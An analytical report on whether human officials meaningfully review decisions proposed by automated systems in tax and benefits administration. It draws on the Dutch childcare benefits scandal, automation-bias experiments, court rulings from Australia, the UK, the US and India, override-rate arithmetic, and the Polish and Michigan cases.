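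Hiding the reasons for a score may help a reviewer judge the evidence more independently. But these officials knew that the system had picked out the case, so they had a reason to be suspicious and no way to check whether the suspicion was justified.

The check could also affect a family before the official reached a conclusion. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately led to the suspension of payments. The regulator says, more cautiously, that a high score could delay the advance payment and that the office paid any arrears once an official had approved the application. Even a delay could be serious for a parent with a nursery bill due that week.

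In 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens nevertheless concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the selected applications, because an employee reviewed them manually. It did not discuss whether an employee who did not know why an application was selected could review it meaningfully. Under its 2024 advice on tax returns, employees should know how the selection rule works, so these reviews would probably not have counted as meaningful.

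### How nationality entered the model and the fraud investigations

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the applicant's risk score, but was not enough on its own to make the score high. The model treated applicants with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

Nationality has some bearing on eligibility because foreign applicants must be living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. A Polish mother registered with a Dutch municipality was eligible if she met the other conditions, yet she received the same extra points as someone with no right to live there. The regulator found that the office could have used a more precise indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit. It therefore judged the existing indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

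Amnesty International argues that the model's ability to learn from experience created a discriminatory loop. If officials check more foreign applicants, they will find more mistakes in those applications, and the model can learn from those mistakes to select still more foreign applicants. This is a real risk, but there is limited evidence that it happened here. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes, which is evidence against a loop that kept getting stronger. Nobody can check the early years properly, because the office did not document the model's training before March 2016.

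Staff also used nationality in manual fraud investigations. In 2013, the tax administration set up a team to tackle organised fraud, and much of its work concerned childcare providers. After a tip from the police or a local health service, staff could look up the parents involved and list their nationalities, including the second nationality of Dutch citizens. According to Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

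The fraud team sometimes looked up risk scores for extra information, but the tax administration said it did not use the model to choose these cases. The staff involved could see the applicants' nationalities and decide for themselves whom to investigate. They had far more freedom than the officials who checked the model's selections, and they used it to discriminate. Giving officials more information and power therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions.

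### What the rules left officials free to do

Even an official who found an innocent explanation might have been unable to act on it. The tax administration could reclaim all of a parent's benefit because a signature was missing from a childcare contract, or because the parent had not paid their full share of the cost.

Suppose a nursery charged €13,000 for a year, and a mother received €12,000 in benefit but paid only €700 of her €1,000 share. She was €300 short, but the office could demand the whole €12,000 back. If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, she would by default be recorded as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, because she had to repay more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether she had acted that way, and the record meant she could not repay in instalments.

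Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small, but had little or no room to adapt the consequences to the family's situation, according to Amnesty International's account, which draws on the parliamentary inquiry and other documents. The fraud work also had to recover enough money to pay for itself, which gave the office a reason to label parents fraudsters.

The mother needed an official who was allowed to reclaim a proportionate amount. A better explanation of her risk score would not have helped her, because an official who knew exactly why the model had selected her would still have found the missing €300 and applied the rule.

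### What the inquiries found

The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. In 2020, a committee of the lower house of the Dutch parliament investigated what ministers had known about the approach to fraud. It found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law (NL Times, 2020). The government resigned in January 2021.

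The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publication. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at why the scandal had been possible. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published in February 2024, blamed all three branches of government, including the courts.

None of these inquiries worked out how many families the model had harmed, but a rough calculation suggests that they were a minority of the victims. At 100 a month, the model would have sent officials about 8,400 applications between 2013 and 2019, probably including some from the same parents. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The monthly number may have varied, and not all of these parents had a confirmed claim, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an assessor who examined only the model would have missed most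 of the problem.

### Experiments on officials who receive advice

The Dutch reviewers did not have the reasons for a score. Better information may not be enough for officials to catch the software's mistakes, because experiments have had mixed results.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants judged teachers after receiving a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The experiment found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert, as they would have if they deferred especially to machines.

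The second experiment, with 904 participants, produced the same result. The researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

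The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, and people could have trusted both too much. A tax authority needs to know how often officials catch a wrong proposal, whether a person or an algorithm produced it.

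*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related pattern in an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime. Dutch police officers trusted and followed the AI's recommendations when these matched their own judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may correct obvious software errors, but they may also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice.

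Medical studies have found stronger evidence of automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes two of them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In the second, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. They made worse choices when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

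These effects may not be the same size in tax work, because a tax official can often check a fact in a document, while a radiologist has to interpret an image. The second study still gives a reason to be careful with explanations. An official may find a clear explanation for a flag, such as "undeclared foreign interest", so convincing that they forget to ask who owns the account.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check a generative AI model's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

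That may be a good way to find errors, but a tax authority could not count skipped cases as reviewed. The participants also wanted a clear description of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a real contribution to make and a chance to discuss cases with colleagues. The study recorded the views of only four small groups, so it is better evidence of what reviewers feel they lack than of what would make them more accurate.

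The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, with 1,400 professionals, on hiring and lending decisions. It compared an AI system designed to reduce bias with one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants did not tend to prefer the fair system's recommendations to the unfair one's. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

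### Authority on paper and in practice

The EDPS lists false assumptions that organisations make about human oversight. Two are that the person supervising a system has the authority to overrule it, and that the software gives them a practical way to do so.

In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially change a person's category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An assessor who read only the official rules would have wrongly concluded that all advisers were free to change categories.

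The paper builds on the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but it treats the means to override a system and the freedom to use them as separate requirements. This distinction is useful when inspecting a tax office because the remedies differ. Adding a reject button solves the problem if the software lacks one, but not if a manager has told staff not to reject proposals.

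The EDPS also advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. It does not offer this as an interpretation of the law, so an authority could follow the law without adopting the presumption. The presumption is still a sensible starting point for an assessor, because the authority can more easily prove that its officials act independently than a taxpayer can prove that they don't.

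Some cases fit none of the options on the screen. Van Eck's *No Taxation Without Automation* proposes a "Kafka button" that would let an official take such a case out of automated handling. The button would help only if an official was already looking at the case and somebody had time to handle it once it was removed. Van Eck, who studied automated decisions at the Dutch tax administration, estimates that computers decide about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns.

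### How to inspect a review

An authority's written description is a poor substitute for watching an official at work. In July 2017, the Dutch tax administration told the regulator in a letter that it did not hold the second nationalities of childcare benefit applicants who were Dutch, or use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the regulator's inspectors visited the benefits office and found a record in its system that listed a person as both Dutch and Turkish. They also obtained the model's scorecards, which showed that citizenship had been an indicator. The office's director admitted that the earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete.

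A tax assessor can do something similar in a day or two:

1. **Choose the cases.** The assessor should pick them from the live queue, because managers may choose tidy ones. They should include a case where the taxpayer has sent an explanation, and sit with a new or temporary official as well as an experienced one.
2. **Watch one review without interrupting.** The assessor notes which documents the official opens, and whether the software's answer appears before the evidence.
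3. **Ask why the software flagged the case.** The official does not need to understand the mathematics, but should be able to name the discrepancy or assumption that needs checking.
4. **Ask what evidence is missing.** The assessor then compares the official's screen with everything the authority holds on the case. If AI has summarised the file, the assessor should read the original letters alongside the summary.
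5. **Have the official change the outcome.** The official should do this in a test copy of the system, to avoid affecting a real taxpayer, and continue until the corrected decision is ready to send.
6. **Ask what happened the last time the official did this on a real case.** A manager's reaction may reveal more than the written policy.

The plumber with undeclared interest from Spain shows what the answers might look like.

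| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the software flag her return? | A Spanish bank reported £2,400 of interest, and she declared none | It had a high risk score |
| What evidence is missing? | Proof of who owns the account, which she says is her mother's | Nothing, because the bank has supplied the amount |
| How would you remove the extra tax? | The official removes it and brings up the corrected letter | The official has never done it and can't find the right screen |
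| Could you stop the bill while you ask her? | Yes, and the official shows how to pause the deadline | The bill goes out on Friday whatever the official does |

Good answers show that an official can review a case properly, but the assessor will need other evidence that they usually do, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching them. Bad answers are more conclusive, because an official who cannot find out during the assessment why a return was sent for review will not be able to in everyday work either.

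A review can still be meaningful if the official doesn't know why the software flagged the return, but not if the official can't change the result, however carefully they read the return.

Asking the official to make a partial change is also a useful test. Suppose the plumber owns the Spanish account jointly with her mother, and half of the interest is hers. The official should be able to tax her on £1,200. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the official must either charge her too much or let her off tax she owes, and may well decide that accepting the full amount is safer.

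## What signatures and case files prove in tax courts

An assessor who visits a tax office can watch an official work through a case, but a court has to reconstruct what happened, often years later, from letters, notes, computer records and witnesses' memories. The court also answers the narrower question of whether the authority met the conditions in a particular tax statute. It may therefore uphold a penalty that nobody examined or, as happened in Australia, refuse to recognise a decision that a taxpayer relied on.

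### The Australian letter that was not a decision

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, who discussed it with both men by phone.

Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter, which he did not read before it went out. In it, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and described this "payout figure" as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

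In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed that the letter read naturally as a promise to settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter met the second requirement, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

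The evidence for this was unusually good. Celantano testified that he had made no such decision, and his notes from the time recorded that he had asked for the tax to be paid "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel more than A$75,000. He kept working on the request after sending the letter, and in April 2015 he wrote a memo recommending that the office refuse most of it. Nobody else had considered the request by the date of the letter.

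Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have judged whether there was a decision by the outward circumstances. Celantano was doing his normal job, had the authority to cancel the interest and meant to send a letter, and anyone receiving that letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr compared it to a letter that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. If an authority could disown such letters because of what its official had been thinking, people could not rely on what it told them. Kerr added that automated systems already made many decisions without any human thought, so the legal concept of a decision had to change.

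The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that, and software that drafts letters has spread since 2018, which makes the doubt look well founded. Pintarich's attempt to take the case to Australia's highest court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

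The ruling concerned only the power to cancel interest, and the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not fit every legal question. Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but he raised those arguments too late for the court to consider.

For an assessor, the case shows that an official letter is weak evidence that anyone decided what is in it. The mental-process test also helped the tax office by letting it withdraw a favourable letter. Daly, in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, describes a demanding version of the rule of law under which officials could not go back on their decisions. That protection is of little use to a taxpayer if the tax office can show that it never made a decision.

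### British notices that no officer signed

British courts have been more willing to treat a computer's output as the authority's own act. Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw were penalised for filing their tax returns late. Such a penalty is valid only if the taxpayer first received a notice to file, which the statute required to come from "an officer of the Board" (an HMRC officer). The lower tribunal expected a named officer's signature. It found none, noticed that the standard letter used "we" instead of "I", and cancelled the penalties.

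HMRC won on appeal. The Upper Tribunal's *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019) held that an officer had to authorise the notice but did not have to be named in it. Four HMRC officers described how the process worked:

- A team of officers set the criteria for who had to file a return.
- Computers searched the database for people who met them.
- Officers checked a sample of 200 cases by hand.
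- A contractor posted the paper notices.

The tribunal found this sufficient, remarking that the law did not require "officers personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes".

The officers had thought about the criteria but did not need to have thought about Rogers or Shaw individually. The ICO does not count such early involvement as meaningful, but it was applying data protection law to decisions about individuals, while the tribunal was asking who had authorised a routine notice. The tribunal did not decide whether officials review cases, so *Rogers and Shaw* does not support an authority's claim that its officials do.

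The tribunal was stricter about computer records. An entry showing that HMRC's system had sent a notice was "relatively weak evidence" by itself, although it could be enough if the taxpayer did not deny receiving the notice. In Peter Marano's later case, the penalties for one late return included a charge of £574,422, and HMRC's evidence was mainly a microfiche record and a computer screenshot. The Upper Tribunal found no proof that an officer had authorised anything, and it could not tell whose computers had produced the documents.

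Marano would have won if Parliament had not changed the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets HMRC itself do anything tax law allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. Parliament also made the section apply as if it had always been in force, except where a taxpayer had won on the point before March 11, 2020.

In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal confirmed that HMRC no longer has to prove that an officer was involved. It only has to show that the notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute.

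The scope of section 103 is less clear. The law firm Travers Smith (2020) thought it appeared to let HMRC automate any function it has under tax legislation. The section's examples include correcting a tax return, which can depend on an officer having reason to believe an entry is wrong. But the Court of Appeal left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement, and remarked that the section was "not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides had agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. The remark was not needed to decide Marano's appeal, so a later court could depart from it.

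Section 103 settles whether a notice is valid under tax law, but it does not make an automated decision a human one under data protection law. It also means that HMRC can win a tax appeal without producing any evidence of what its officials did, so an assessor could learn nothing about the quality of their reviews from even a long run of victories.

### The American supervisor's signature

US law takes the opposite approach for many tax penalties by requiring a particular person's approval. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposes a penalty must personally approve it in writing. Congress passed the rule in 1998 to stop IRS agents from threatening unjustified penalties to push taxpayers into settling. If the approval is missing or late, a court can cancel a penalty that the taxpayer otherwise deserved.

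The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), regulations that took effect on December 23, 2024, set a low standard for approval. They accept any writing, on paper or electronic, that the supervisor made to signify assent. The IRS cited several rulings in support, including a 2008 decision that accepted a stamp in place of a handwritten signature. In a 2022 ruling it also cited, the Tax Court refused to let a taxpayer cross-examine the agent and the supervisor, because written approval was already on file and their answers would be "immaterial and wholly irrelevant".

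Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025) explains that tax advisers and others had asked the IRS to require digital signatures with a time recorded by software, because the case *Lakepoint Land II* had raised concerns about backdated approvals. The IRS agreed that such signatures might be good practice but refused to require them, since a technical slip could then cancel a proper penalty. It also pointed out that no court had found an employee using a penalty as a bargaining chip.

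The concern about technical slips is reasonable, but it applies less to a timestamp, because software can add one automatically. A timestamp would show when the supervisor approved the penalty, but not whether the supervisor had read the file. The rule does not require proof of that either, so a supervisor can comply with it by signing 50 penalties without reading any of the files.

The date of approval matters because early approval is better evidence of a real choice. A supervisor who sees the penalty only after months of argument may be reluctant to drop it. Under the regulations, a supervisor can approve most penalties at any time before the IRS sends the notice that lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court, and three federal appeals courts have taken a similar view. The Tax Court has often required approval earlier, before the IRS first formally tells the taxpayer about the penalty. The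 IRS replies that the statute doesn't contain this earlier deadline and that a supervisor remains free to refuse until the notice goes out.

### How the signature rule rewards automation

Section 6751(b) exempts any penalty that is "automatically calculated through electronic means". Craig and Maria Walquist's case tested this exemption. On their 2014 return they left out $1,215 of unemployment benefit and claimed a deduction of $87,648 on the theory that US currency was not lawful money. ACE, the software that runs many of the IRS's audits by mail, calculated that they owed another $13,832 and added a penalty of 20%, or $2,766. They did not reply to its letter, and five weeks later it issued the formal notice without any examiner having reviewed the penalty.

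The Tax Court ruled that no supervisor had to approve the penalty. Its opinion, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019), relied on the exemption's wording and purpose. The software applied a fixed percentage once the unpaid tax passed a threshold, and a penalty that no person has considered can hardly be used as a bargaining chip.

Both points are sound, and the Walquists were unsympathetic litigants, whom the court fined a further $12,500 for wasting its time. But the arithmetic determines only whether the penalty applies in the first place. The law also excuses taxpayers who had reasonable cause for their mistake, and software cannot determine whether they did if they never responded. An article in Tax Notes warned that the ruling could harm many poor taxpayers, which is plausible given how many of the IRS's postal audits go unanswered.

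The exemption has since covered other penalties. In *ATL & Sons* (2019), the US Tax Court applied it to a computer-generated charge for filing a company's return late, a charge that needs only a date and a formula. A later ruling, described in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, extended the exemption to a penalty for employers and others who intentionally disregard their duty to file certain forms. A computer program had determined that penalty after the taxpayer failed to answer a letter, even though intent depends on a person's state of mind and an unanswered letter is weak evidence of it.

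Under the 2024 regulations, a penalty loses the exemption if the taxpayer challenges it, or the tax behind it, and an IRS employee works on the case. One commenter objected to the second condition, because the IRS could keep the exemption by ignoring a taxpayer's letter. The IRS replied that its handling of letters was outside the scope of the regulations.

The law makes a little human involvement riskier for a tax office than none. Suppose an office plans 1,000 penalties of $2,000 each, and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to check one. If examiners propose the penalties, supervisors spend 250 hours checking them, and the office could also lose $40,000 in penalties if 2% of the approvals turn out to be missing or late. If software proposes the same penalties and no taxpayer replies, the office avoids both the review time and the possible loss. But if an examiner glances at a file to see whether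 the taxpayer has an obvious excuse, the signature requirement may apply again, and with it the risk of losing the penalty.

There is no evidence that the IRS automated its audits for this reason. ACE was running them by 2007, a decade before a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had to prove in court that a supervisor had approved each penalty. But the rule now gives the agency a reason not to add people to the process. Section 103 avoids this problem in Britain by removing the safeguard for everyone, so HMRC gains no legal advantage in a tax appeal by keeping officers away from a case.

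### Indian courts and mechanical approval

Indian courts have been more willing to examine whether the official who signed actually reviewed the case. When Indian tax officials assess someone after searching their premises, a more senior officer generally has to approve the draft first. In *Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024), the Delhi High Court refused to restore assessments that a tribunal had struck down because the senior officer had approved them mechanically. The officer had approved 43 cases in a single day, and the approval contained no statement that the officer had read the drafts.

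Forty-three approvals in a seven-hour day leave less than ten minutes for each, unless the officer had studied the drafts earlier. The count was more persuasive because the approval contained no sign of earlier study.

In October 2025, the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment of the company KMG Wires that relied on nonexistent court decisions. The judges warned officials to verify AI results before relying on them. An invented case is unusually strong evidence of a poor review, because anyone who looked it up would have found the problem. But it proves only that nobody checked that part of the reasoning. The official might still have examined the company's accounts carefully, and the company might still have owed some of the tax.

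### The British duty to make reasonable inquiries

Under British public law, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. This test comes closer to meaningful human involvement than any rule about signatures. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords ruling on a school reorganisation dispute. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this "duty of inquiry" as part of the wider requirement that public bodies act rationally.

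Suppose the plumber has told HMRC in writing that the Spanish account belongs to her mother, and HMRC taxes her on the interest without asking who owns it. Under *Tameside*, she could argue that HMRC failed to make an obvious inquiry, and an officer's signature on the bill would not rebut that argument.

The duty still leaves the authority a good deal of freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough, because the test is rationality. The usual way to enforce the duty is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Few people would start such a case over a £100 penalty. In *Rogers and Shaw*, the Upper Tribunal quoted an earlier ruling that judicial review is expensive compared with a tax appeal, and that the time limit has often passed before the taxpayer has missed the filing deadline.

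An ordinary tax appeal may correct the bill without anyone asking how the official reached it. *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) discusses a hypothetical taxpayer whose tax authority cannot explain a bill that an algorithm produced. Zußner expects that an Austrian court would establish the facts itself and replace the decision. The chapter's German contributors expect much the same in Germany, where a suspicion generated by the algorithm would not be enough to justify the bill. Such an appeal helps the taxpayer who brings it but produces no finding about whether officials are reviewing other people's cases.

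### What counted as proof

The rulings differ mainly because the statutes asked for different things.

| Ruling | What the court looked for | Evidence that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*, Australia | A conclusion in an official's mind | The official's testimony, notes and later conduct | The letter was not a decision |
| *Rogers and Shaw*, UK | An officer's authority for the notice | Officers' account of how they set the criteria | The notices were valid |
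| *Marano*, UK | A notice from HMRC | The taxpayer accepted that HMRC had sent it | The penalties stood |
| *Walquist*, US | A supervisor's approval, unless the penalty was automatic | No person had reviewed the penalty | No approval was needed |
| *Shiv Kumar Nayyar*, India | A senior officer's independent judgement | 43 approvals in a day and no sign that the officer had read the drafts | The assessments fell |

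Only the Australian and Indian courts looked closely at whether someone had thought about the individual case, so their evidence is the most useful to an assessor.

### How to read a case file

Reasons are most convincing when an assessor can check them against the documents. "Explanation considered and rejected" could appear in any file. A better note on the plumber's case would be: "Letter of March 3 says the account is her mother's. The bank lists the plumber as sole owner. Asked for the account agreement on March 10." Each of these statements could turn out to be false, so confirming them makes the note more convincing.

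Generative AI has made detailed reasons easier to produce, so detail alone no longer shows that an official has read the file. Besides checking the access log, the assessor should look up a few of the cases and documents that the reasons cite. Comparing the wording with other files from the same week also helps. Standard paragraphs explaining the law are normal, but identical findings about different people's evidence are suspicious.

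The order of timestamped events often matters more than how long the review took. If an official approved a bill on Tuesday and the taxpayer's documents reached the file on Wednesday, the official cannot have considered them. The assessor should use times that the system recorded automatically, since an official can type any date into a note.

When an official approves cases in bulk, the assessor needs to check the underlying files. The assessor can pick several cases from the batch and look for earlier work on each one, such as a question to the taxpayer or a correction to the draft. If the official changed some of the drafts before approving the batch, that is good evidence that the official read the drafts.

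Notes about questions an official has not yet decided can be as revealing as notes of a decision. Celantano's notes were persuasive because he wrote them before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Reasons that an authority adds after a taxpayer appeals are much weaker evidence, because whoever writes them already knows which decision to defend.

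## Why approval and override rates can mislead

Reading case files is slow, so an assessor can cover only a small sample. A tax authority can much more easily calculate the share of the software's proposals that officials approve across all its cases. The override rate is the share they change or reject, so a 98% approval rate means a 2% override rate. Those rates could mean that officials are rubber-stamping proposals, as a critic may conclude, or that the software is accurate, as the authority may conclude.

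### How the override rate is made up

Officials override a proposal either because it is wrong and they notice, or because it is right and they change it by mistake. The override rate therefore depends on three things:

- e, the error rate, is the share of the software's proposals that are wrong.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of those wrong proposals that officials notice and correct.
- f is the share of correct proposals that officials wrongly change.

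Corrected errors make up e × d of all proposals. The correct proposals make up 1 − e of the total, and officials wrongly change a share f of them. Adding the two gives:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The authority can count overrides in its casework system, but it usually doesn't know e, d or f. Very different offices can therefore report the same override rate, as in this example with 100,000 proposals in each office.

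| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Correct proposals wrongly changed (f) | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** | **5%** |
| Errors corrected | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| New errors by officials | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | **0** | **8,000** | **11,000** |

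Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A makes no wrong decisions and B makes 8,000. Office C has the highest override rate and seems the most vigilant, but its taxpayers would be better off without review, because the software alone would have made fewer mistakes (10,000).

The override rate is much more useful if an assessor can learn the error rate from another source. Each correction requires an override, so the share of errors that officials caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, for example, 46% of the matches investigated turned out to be wrong. If staff had overridden only 2% of such matches, they could have caught at most about 4% of the wrong ones.

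### Why the error rate is hard to learn

A tax authority's own records are a poor guide to how often its software is wrong, partly because officials rarely check the returns that the software doesn't select. Mistakes in those returns probably won't appear in any count. At best, the authority learns how often the software's proposals are wrong, but not how often the software should have made a proposal and didn't.

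When taxpayers don't reply, the authority normally records the proposal as correct, which can hide errors. Suppose software proposes removing a tax credit from 1,000 people. Half of them reply, and 200 of those prove that they qualify. The other 500 don't reply and lose the credit. The authority records 200 errors, or 20%. If those who didn't reply were entitled to the credit as often as those who did, the real figure would be 40%. It might be lower, since people who know they don't qualify have less reason to reply, but the authority can't tell without investigating some of the unanswered cases.

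Appeals are also a biased sample. Many people will pay an incorrect £80 bill because disputing it would take a day, so counting successful appeals as a share of all decisions makes the software look better than it is. Counting them as a share of appeals can make it look worse than it is, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

These gaps can carry over into the next version of the software if the authority trains it on past results. When an official at office B approves a wrong proposal, the training data records that proposal as correct. Across all 100,000 cases, the data marks only the 2,000 errors that officials caught, so the software appears to be 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate. A new model trained on this data can learn to repeat the missed errors. If the authority then tests the model against the same records, it will count the repeated errors as correct.

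### Polish job centres

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. Research on these centres shows why staff may accept results they don't believe in. Although this is not a tax case, the counsellors had much the same choice as a reviewing official. About 30% of people went into the third profile, for which most job centres had little help to offer.

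AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that counsellors overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that staff accepted 99.4% of profiles, which would mean they changed about 6 in every 1,000.

Counsellors had reasons to leave a profile unchanged that had nothing to do with whether it was right. They were short of time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to the draft guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the staff handbook also warned them that the system recorded every change. During the pilot, a trainer who had helped to design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

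The counsellors' opinions are also evidence against reading the low rate as agreement. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data was unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their analysis. None of this shows how often the profiles were wrong, because a badly designed model can still put many people in a sensible group, and the "correct" profile is harder to determine than what someone owes in tax.

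The override rate also missed some of the influence that counsellors did have. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. In the software's interview, counsellors asked an open question about the main obstacle to finding work, then had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could have picked a different option and accepted the result, which the statistics would have recorded as an approval.

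A tax official could correct an income figure before running the calculation, so an assessor should ask whether the authority counts changes to the inputs or only rejections of the final proposal.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, a later review showed how often decisions were wrong after staff had been involved. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. MiDAS was not a tax system, but the state collected some of the money from people's tax refunds. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, drawing on court documents and interviews with lawyers, describes how MiDAS sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that people might have had no reason to check. They had 10 days to respond before a letter told them they had been charged with fraud.

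The state later reviewed every case in which it had penalised someone who did not appeal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

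Other figures for Michigan come from earlier, incomplete reviews. The often-quoted 93% appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), when the state had checked only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim figure of 47.5% for cases with staff involvement. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 such cases it had reviewed.

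The final review also shows that a lack of appeals is weak evidence that findings were correct. The state reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Only 4,955 cases from the same period, about one in 14 of all the fraud cases, had gone through an appeal.

The error rate was 44% in cases investigators handled and 85% in the others, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received different kinds of cases. The 44% also covers only people who ended up with a penalty, so anyone an investigator cleared would not be in the table. The investigators' override rate is therefore unknown. It could have been 1% or 50%, but many wrong findings got past them in either case.

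In the interim results, 72% of the reversals involved the agency's practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter, so careless reviewing was probably not the main reason for them. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 every week, including the weeks she claimed for. An investigator who accepted this method could have reviewed her file carefully and still confirmed the fraud finding. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

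Some of the other reversals are harder to excuse. In 5% of them, or about 340 cases, the agency found that it had not overpaid the person, so there could have been no fraud. An investigator who had checked the basic facts should have noticed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, so a phone call at the time might have prevented the mistake.

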